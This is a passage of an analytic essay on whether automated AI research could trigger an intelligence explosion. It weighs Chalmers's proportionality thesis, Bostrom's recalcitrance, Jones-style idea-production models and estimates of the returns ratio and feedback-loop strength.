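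Finally, in the hard-step model, the chance of a breakthrough stays the same from year to year. That may be roughly true for a planet already full of microbes, but the effort put into AI research can grow. Suppose a breakthrough would take 1,000 years on average at today's level of effort. If effort doubled every year, researchers would do that much work within nine and a half years. Compounding gains elsewhere in AI could therefore make even a very rare discovery arrive soon.

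This calculation assumes that twice as much effort makes the discovery twice as likely in a given year. It would fail if AI needed something that extra research could not speed up, just as early animals may have needed oxygen.

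## Does greater intelligence always bring proportionately better AI design?

A more intelligent AI system might well be better at designing AI systems, whereas a more intelligent ape does not make natural selection any better at designing brains. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on an assumption about how much better the AI system would be. The philosopher David Chalmers isolated that assumption by restating the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

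### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues from three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

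"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each premise has an exception for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or the AI systems themselves may not want more intelligent successors.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people should eventually be able to simulate a brain. For the second, he argues that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, because programs and learning algorithms nearly always leave room for improvement. Some methods lack that room. For example, people produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't refine the process until it yields geniuses.

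The third premise relies on repetition, so it depends on the claim that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. More exactly, if one system is 10% more intelligent than another, the most intelligent system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

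Let human intelligence be 1, and suppose people can design a system with an intelligence of 1.1. According to the thesis, that system can design one of at least 1.21, and the gains compound. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A gain of 10% might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next round, then 2.5%, and so on.

| Rounds completed | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
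|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 |

As in Yudkowsky's fizzle, the halving gains lead to a ceiling, here less than 22% above the human level. If gains shrink more slowly, there may be no ceiling, but progress can still be very slow. With gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but doubling it would take about 620 rounds and increasing it tenfold would take about six billion rounds.

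The thesis alone does not imply that intelligence will increase. If every designer could only build systems 90% as intelligent as itself, the thesis would still hold, but intelligence would decline with each generation. Chalmers therefore separately assumes that people can design something more intelligent than themselves.

His conclusion also doesn't require the thesis to hold forever. He suggests restricting it to one class of AI systems and to fewer than about 100 rounds. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 rounds are enough when each brings a 10% gain.

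This restricted version cannot show that progress accelerates without limit. Even the unrestricted version doesn't imply acceleration, because a gain of 10% in every round is ordinary exponential growth if every round takes the same time. Chalmers gets a singularity by assuming that each generation is also twice as fast as the last. The rounds then shorten as in the simplified Solomonoff model, and both speed and intelligence become infinite. He accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop this.

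Whether the thesis holds also depends on how we measure intelligence. Suppose we gave the compounding systems in the table scores of 10, 11, 12, 13 and so on. The systems would be the same, but the gains would be 10%, 9.1% and 8.3%, and the thesis would fail. Chalmers responds that the measure has to match our intuitive idea of intelligence. He also offers a version that replaces intelligence with a narrower ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability. An explosion in programming ability would matter mainly if better programmers also tended to be better at other things, such as science.

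### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought time into the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, gives his equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

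To predict growth from the equation, we need to specify how design effort and recalcitrance change. Suppose an AI system does all the design work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. For a singularity, recalcitrance must fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom considers the case where recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, which gives the power law with p = 2.

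*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) takes an example from Bostrom's book in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. These numbers follow if people alone would have doubled intelligence every 18 months and the AI starts by contributing as much effort as they do. Changing only the assumption about recalcitrance, with the same initial pace, gives very different results.

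| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Intelligence after 18 months, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | infinite |
| Stays constant | 3 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 2.1 |

Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, has fallen is that computing systems had doubled in capacity about every 18 months. If people achieved this with constant effort, recalcitrance must have fallen in proportion to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence.

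Thorstad, also a philosopher, disputes both parts of this. The effort wasn't constant, because maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Growth in capacity also isn't the same as growth in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Performance in chess, Go and weather prediction improved at best linearly while the computation used grew exponentially.

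Thorstad's point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. He concludes that chips became more recalcitrant, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, not per doubling. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If the effort rose only 18-fold, the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. It fell more slowly than Bostrom assumed, but still fast enough for a singularity in his model.

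Thorstad's point about capacity is more serious. If intelligence rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of transistors, the same history means that recalcitrance rose 18-fold. To choose between these results, we need a measure of intelligence on which an AI with twice the score does twice as much design work. It isn't obvious that either transistor counts or chess ratings have that property.

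Bostrom also gives more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as that programmers could quickly streamline the first simulated brain, or that an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* calls spare hardware and unread text one-off gains that AI developers have probably used up, and concludes that the case for fast growth must rest on a huge increase in effort. But if that effort comes from the AI itself and grows in proportion to its intelligence, growth is still only exponential when recalcitrance is constant.

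### From chimpanzee brains to human brains

Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about how much harder intelligence becomes to improve as it increases. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better brain design. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken much longer than the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. Natural selection did not become a more capable designer with each improvement, and Yudkowsky infers that a designer that did would have progressed faster and faster.

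He also argues from the energy brains use, about 20% of the body's total in humans. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough uses efficient bulbs to save electricity. Human ancestors evolved larger brains instead, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, at least up to the present size.

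Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate across people and generations. A species might begin accumulating knowledge only once, in which case further improvements in brains would bring nothing comparable. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only slightly past this threshold, since AI systems could copy themselves and transfer complete skills. He also sees no reason to think that we have passed every important threshold. This is a good answer to the claim that no large gains remain, but it doesn't show that the next gains would be as large as those from language. He acknowledges that going from no accumulation to a little could be worth more than all later improvements in accumulation.

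The evidence from brains makes it less likely that recalcitrance rises steeply just above the human level. But Yudkowsky thinks selection for intelligence probably strengthened during human evolution, so the effort may not have been constant here either. And because natural selection did the designing, the record is evidence only of how hard brains are to improve, not of whether a more intelligent designer is a proportionately better one.

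### Turing and the average person

Chalmers offers only brief evidence on that question. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to lead to a large difference in what they design, in this case the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance". He also expects a 10% increase in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10%, but, as Thorstad points out, this only restates the thesis.

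Thorstad objects that the comparison doesn't connect intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad also argues that it isn't obvious that Turing's design ability was only slightly above average, or that his machines could design anything themselves.

His main objection is that the thesis covers every level of intelligence, but the evidence comes from only a small part of that range. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. High returns then are compatible with much lower returns later. Suppose that intelligence starts at the human level and grows by 10% in each of the first twenty rounds, after which each percentage gain is half the last. Even perfectly precise measurements of those twenty rounds would fit the thesis exactly. Intelligence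 would by then be 6.7 times the human level, but it would never rise above about 7.4 times.

To support even the restricted thesis, Chalmers would need observations from many of the 49 rounds, or a reason to think that returns at one level of intelligence resemble those at the next. A comparison between two people provides neither. His argument shows that superintelligence follows if the gains stay large enough for several dozen rounds, but he gives little reason to believe they will.

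Chalmers partly agrees. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, he regrets that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, because his argument's success may largely depend on it. One commentator, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replies that he had defined each new system as exceeding the last by at least a fixed minimum. This resolves the logical objection, but whether anyone could always design such a system remains an open question.

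Chalmers also repeats a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A "superteacher" better than any existing teacher could teach even better teachers, so there should be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts that a proportionality thesis holds for teaching, because the limits of pupils' brains may cause diminishing returns. AI designers don't have to work with a fixed brain, so their returns could be better. But the two arguments have the same form, so the form alone can't establish that an explosion would follow.

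### Who has the burden of proof?

Thorstad argues that strong evidence is needed to show that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He gives this claim a low initial probability because rapid growth often slows down, as world population growth did. He thinks it isn't enough to describe how AI's intelligence might grow this way.

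In the comments on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, one reader replies that the economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so further acceleration would not be extraordinary. Thorstad disagrees, saying in the discussion of Harris's *Summary* (2024) that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential. But a sequence of ever faster exponentials, like Hanson's growth modes, is also an acceleration over the whole period. The reader's case is instead weak because growth stopped following the predicted acceleration in the 1960s. We therefore cannot settle from history how low the initial probability should be.

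Thorstad also writes that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. Weak arguments for the hypothesis can't establish this, though they justify low confidence in it if it was improbable to begin with. To show that growth will probably slow down, he has to rely on his other arguments, which are that ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks arise and physical limits intervene.

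### How long does acceleration have to last?

Many of Thorstad's critics defend a weaker claim than the one he attacks. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Harris's summary, takes the singularity hypothesis to mean roughly that "growth will accelerate a lot", and suggests testing it by whether the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade. That requires growth of about 26% a year, seven times the average in the first two decades of this century. Growth could reach that rate without the proportionality thesis holding for dozens of rounds.

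In the same discussion, Jaime Sevilla points out that the feedback from output to AI workers described earlier can make growth hyperbolic even when ideas get harder to find. With weaker assumptions, he says, growth could still become up to ten times as fast as in today's leading economies. Thorstad answers that this last claim is about a jump to a higher growth rate, not a rate that keeps rising. That distinction is correct, so Sevilla's weaker scenario isn't evidence for unbounded growth rates, though a tenfold jump would still be important.

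Another of Kruus's readers asks why an intelligence explosion would have to last more than a few days. The reply is that a short acceleration would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. But a lot of growth can fit into a short time, as in the last weeks of the hyperbola in the first table. Whether a brief acceleration matters depends on the level it reaches, which could be high or low.

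In another reply, the reader who appealed to long-run growth proposes measuring the research that AI systems do, in units of a human researcher's year of work, instead of measuring their intelligence. If AI research lowers the cost of a unit fast enough, the total amount of research can grow hyperbolically even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. This measure also avoids the problem with Bostrom's units because it counts design work directly. The proposal doesn't establish whether the cost would fall fast enough.

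Chalmers has a similar fallback argument in case AI never becomes much more intelligent than people. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would have to work almost 160 million times as fast as the project did. Its ideas would not have to be better than theirs, but it would need enough computing power to run at that speed, and any experiments would have to be fast enough too.

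## Could automated research outrun diminishing returns?

If we count the research that AI systems do, Good's argument depends on which of two effects is stronger. Each improvement lets the same computer chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. But it also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain may be harder to find. Economists have had a standard equation for diminishing returns to research since the 1990s, and it needs only a small change to describe AI systems that do the research.

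Eth and Davidson, in their Forethought report, illustrate the race between automated research and diminishing returns with AI systems that write papers. At first, a fixed stock of chips runs one system, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips run two systems. Suppose that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two systems need three months to write six papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

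Now suppose that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but the workforce also doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows less than twofold and slows down if it grows more.

### Jones's equation for ideas

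The economist Charles Jones introduced the general form of this model in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

(dA/dt)/A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency of AI software. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

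The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29% if β is 0.5 and by 41% if β is 0.75.

As long as people do the research and their number grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r times that rate, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio. In that case, r is also the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

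To automate the research, let AI systems replace the people and hold the stock of chips fixed at H. The number of AI researchers is H × A, since twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. If we put H × A in place of I and multiply both sides by A, we get:

dA/dt = θ × H^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the power law from earlier, with p = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. The table compares two cases with λ = 0.6.

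| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Exponent p | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Growth of A while the number of human researchers grows by 10% a year | 12% a year | 8% a year |
| Each doubling of A after automation | 7% shorter than the last | 11% longer than the last |
| A ten years after automation, starting from 1 and growing at first by 100% a year | infinite | about 450 |

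Before automation, the two cases look similar, with steady growth of 12% or 8% a year. Automation then leads to an explosion in one case and a slowdown in the other. r is useful because researchers can try to estimate it from human research, before AI systems can do the work alone.

### What parallel work changes

Two fields can have the same r for different reasons. In one, researchers may work well in parallel but run out of ideas quickly. In the other, they may get in each other's way but have plenty of ideas left. The table shows how much efficiency grows in the year after full automation if the first doubling takes one month.

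| Returns ratio r | A after one year if λ = 1 | A after one year if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 46 | 109 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 2 | infinite after 3.4 months | infinite after 5.3 months |
| 3 | infinite after 2.7 months | infinite after 4.1 months |

For a given r, a lower λ makes an explosion slower and a slowdown gentler, but it doesn't turn one into the other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a related 2026 report by Trammell for the research organisation Epoch AI. Judging by the report's title, Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research.

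The table also shows how fast progress can be without an explosion. Eth and Davidson note that with an r of 0.7, software could improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They compare this with the current yearly improvement of the best AI systems, which comes partly from more and better chips.

Parallel work matters most when research is first automated. Eth and Davidson expect that the chips used to train a frontier model will soon be able to run millions of copies of it. But if λ is 0.6, a workforce a thousand times larger speeds up research only 63-fold. Their own rough guess is much lower, that software efficiency might go from doubling every six months to every month or two.

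### Harder ideas do not imply a low r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones et al., 2020) compared how fast technologies improved with how fast research on them grew, and concluded that research productivity had fallen in field after field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses this evidence to argue that technologies from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

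This shows that β is above zero, but an explosion depends on whether β is above λ. For Moore's law, the 18-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites amounts to growth of about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5. Chip research became much less productive, but its returns were still far above what an explosion would require if chips could do the research.

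The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement in 2026. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would lower r and make an explosion less likely. Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find but still consider an explosion quite likely.

For the whole economy, r seems to be much lower than for chips. Roodman estimates that each doubling of technology makes research about eight times less productive, which would mean a β of 3. Even if λ is 1, r would then be only about a third.

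### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues describe four ways to estimate r. The simplest, which Bloom and his co-authors used, divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research input. A second fits a straight line to the logarithms of the data. The other two model progress as partly random, and one of them also uses prior beliefs about plausible values, which helps when there is little data.

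Dividing the growth rates works only if both have been steady for a long time. If a field stopped hiring, its research input would stop growing while the existing researchers kept making progress. The ratio would then be infinite, even though ideas had not become easier to find.

Epoch AI has estimated r for several kinds of software. Eth and Davidson collect these estimates and add rougher ones of their own.

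| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for yes-or-no logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

Most of these values are above 1, but the range for image recognition, the software field that Eth and Davidson consider most relevant to AI, extends well below 1. That range also doesn't account for the possibility that Epoch measured research input incorrectly. An unpublished preliminary analysis by Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

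The figure for algorithms in general is poorly supported. It comes from dividing the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. Most of those programmers were not trying to invent better algorithms. Close to half of the algorithm families had hardly improved, so the median lies near the boundary between families that progressed rapidly and families with an r of almost zero.

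Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates. Better training methods combine with better prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding, which might double r. AI systems also gain abilities that efficiency figures miss, which might double it again. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers had more computing power each year in the period the data cover, which may explain part of the progress. Assuming a fixed stock of chips, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

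The threshold of 1 is the midpoint of that range in ratio terms, since 0.5 is half of it and 2 is twice it. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are large enough to put the estimate on either side of 1.

### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

The estimates would be uncertain even without those adjustments, because researchers disagree about both growth rates that go into r. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast algorithms for language models improve, measured by the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance. For pretraining alone, one study found a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for frontier models, and another found a factor of 3. An estimate for the whole development process is a factor of 10.

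The growth of research input is uncertain too. The staff of frontier AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, but this counts all employees. The world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year, but companies use only some of those chips for research. Combining these figures gives very different values of r.

| Yearly improvement of algorithms | r if research input doubles every year | r if research input grows 3.3-fold every year |
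|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.9 |

For the two middle rows, the choice of input alone decides whether r is above 1.

Better statistics would not solve this problem. Erdil and colleagues suggest testing whether a measure of research input can at least predict progress better than the assumption that research has no effect. They write that many measures fail this test in practice. Nobody thinks research is useless, so the data are probably too poor. If researchers can't tell λ from zero in a data set, they can't learn much about λ/β from it either.

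Erdil and colleagues also discuss how to choose the input. For computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, which lowers the estimate of r.

Progress can be irregular. The open-source chess program Stockfish improved fairly smoothly from 2013 to 2024, except for a jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. One jump in eleven years is too little data to estimate reliably how often such jumps occur.

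### What if r falls?

The returns ratio, r, cannot stay above 1 forever if a fixed stock of chips has a maximum possible performance. Eth and Davidson note that r must fall to zero at that limit, but they see no reason for the limit to be only slightly above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. They argue that humans are probably just the first animals intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. They also expect those first systems to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

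These are reasons to expect room for improvement, but r could fall below 1 long before the limit. Even a short period with r above 1 could matter, though. Suppose that λ is 1, the first doubling takes a month, and r is 2 for ten doublings and 0.5 from then on. The first ten doublings take 3.3 months. Efficiency then increases only linearly, but by the end of the year it has grown about 170,000-fold. If r were 1 throughout, it would have grown 4,096-fold.

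### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

An r above 1 leads to an explosion only after AI has taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people and AI systems work together. They describe AI progress as a network of causes and use elasticities to measure its links. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities along a feedback loop to find its strength.

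Their basic model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how hard the next improvement is, which gives an elasticity of 1 − β. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, AI progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds researchers or chips. In the fully automated model above, the second loop has a strength of λ, so the sum is 1 − β + λ, which equals p.

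They rearrange this condition so that three measurable numbers, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

- the returns ratio r
- the percentage increase in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage increase in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Because the index behaves like a logarithm, they treat each additional point as roughly a fixed percentage gain. They set r to 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both tripled every year. From past data, they estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. The loop is then self-sustaining if each additional point makes research about 15% more productive.

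One estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

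The loop's strength would then be 0.56, so it would need to be about 1.8 times stronger to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Staff also tend to report gains on their own tasks, but research as a whole depends on experiments too.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would be the same, but each of the last four points would raise productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of each point is probably growing. So their calculation is better evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period than that it is too weak now.

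The result also depends on r. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and the loop's strength 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But a tenfold rate doesn't fit well with the rest of the calculation. Combined with training runs that use four to five times as much computation each year, it should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, whereas Claude models took more than a year to gain 16 points.

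Cunningham and colleagues use another method to estimate how much research effort depends on AI capability. They assume that companies spend their research budgets efficiently. This dependence then equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with additional ones. They estimate the second factor at 0.15 to 0.3 per index point.

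With r still at 1, the loop can therefore be self-sustaining only if running AI researchers takes up at least about half of the research budget. At the lower end of the range, even the whole budget would not be quite enough. No company has published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anything up to 100%.

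Eth and Davidson consider an explosion quite likely, while Cunningham and colleagues find the current loop too weak, partly because Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that do all the research and Cunningham and colleagues consider systems that do part of it. If the share of the budget going to AI researchers rose close to 100%, Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would give a loop strength between 1 and 2. Whether it could rise that far depends on how much research still needs expensive experiments or human work.

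### Naam's estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but thinks a runaway process would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

If he measures the loop in the same way as Cunningham and colleagues, his estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With their other numbers unchanged, AI would have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, not four times. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported similar gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean that the loop has to become about 4 to 7 times stronger. Much of the disagreement could therefore depend on how far one trusts the estimates by Anthropic's staff.

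Naam bases his scepticism partly on OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks. OpenAI's models completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes without help. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and did no better in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. At Anthropic, AI systems contributed to or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

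These figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet do AI research alone. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a system that needs frequent help can still save a researcher a lot of time. The lack of improvement is also hard to interpret, because researchers may give their AI systems harder tasks as the systems get better. The success rate for tasks of a given length can then stay the same while the systems take over more of the work. Naam himself stresses that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

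### When several technologies improve each other

AI systems could improve chips as well as software, and better chips would run more AI researchers. Suppose r is 0.6 for both software and chips, λ is 1, and AI systems divide their work between the two in fixed proportions. Automated research on either one alone would slow down. But the size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency times chip performance, so the two values of r add up to 1.2, and the combined loop has a singularity.

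In 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek developed a general theory of such networks, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. In this theory, the elasticities form a matrix whose entries show how strongly each technology or input speeds up the growth of every other. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the network as a whole amplifies its own growth, and progress accelerates if it exceeds 1. In the example with two technologies, each has an exponent p of 0.33 on its own, but the eigenvalue for both together is 1.33.

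The network can also include money. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. If the loop through research has a strength of 0.56, the loops through money would have to contribute 0.44 for the total to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate this contribution because doing so would require five more elasticities. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors have funded most of their spending, so revenue alone does not determine how much they can spend.

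Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion about which technologies need to be involved. According to the paper, acceleration is more likely than not from software alone, or from software and better chip designs together. Eventual acceleration is very likely if AI also automates chip production.

In the models with more technologies, acceleration is more likely but also slower. A better algorithm can be in use within days, while a better chip has to be manufactured first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more broadly that singularities are harder to reach than recent models inspired by economics suggest, because those models leave out generation times. But a network with an eigenvalue of 1.33 could still produce very fast growth before these delays became important.

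### Acceleration in only some abilities

The loop could also weaken because AI systems may get better at some parts of AI research and not at others, a possibility hidden by treating AI capability as one number. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two steps that each account for half the computing cost. If AI makes one step ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Making that step a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain to 1.98, and it can never reach 2 unless the other step improves as well. They call the result a growth spurt, and while it lasts, growth rates may rise just as they would at the start of an explosion.

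Some researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster. Some of these improvements have low limits. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

The loop could also accelerate AI research without having much effect elsewhere. AI systems might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, mathematics and code while improving only slowly at work that is harder to check. Hanson expects something like this in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* and doubts that accelerating gains in mathematics and coding would soon have huge social effects. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities, but they note that a narrow acceleration could lead to a broad one. For example,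 a system that only optimises algorithms might discover how to learn from far less data.

### Measuring the returns directly

Ho and Whitfill (2025) say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree wildly about how much automated researchers would speed up progress. Some expect several years of progress in one year, while others expect the feedback loop to stop because ideas become harder to find or computing power runs short. Historical data cannot easily separate these two obstacles, because the number of researchers and their computing power grew together. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat them as separate obstacles, and an intelligence explosion has to overcome both.

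AI companies could run experiments to separate the effects of labour and computing power on research progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. Using AI systems as the additional labour would make this cheaper. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

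If managers said that doubling both would bring 50% more progress, λ would be about 0.6. To estimate β, the companies would also have to repeat the experiment as their algorithms improved and measure how much less the same research achieved each time.

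## Would compute, experiments or unautomated tasks hold the rate down?

The model of fully automated research has a single input, the number of AI researchers. In practice, researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models software progress with two inputs, cognitive labour, which grows as software improves, and computing power for experiments, which stays constant. People are also an input while AI systems can do only part of the research. Progress can keep accelerating only if the growing input can make up for the constant ones.

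### Ideas without experiments

Suppose each advance in AI requires ten ideas and one experiment. A company that has ten ideas and runs one experiment a day makes one advance a day. If AI researchers produce 10,000 ideas a day but the company runs only one experiment, it still makes one advance a day. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. If researchers could work out the result of any experiment by thinking for long enough, ideas and experiments would be perfect substitutes.

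Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere in between. Economists often describe them with a constant-elasticity formula, which Whitfill and Wu apply to AI research:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is the cognitive labour of people and AI systems, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

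The table shows how much research effort grows if γ is 0.5, K stays at 1 and L rises from 1.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| 1.25 | 96 | 42,000 | unlimited |
| infinite | 500 | 500,000 | unlimited |

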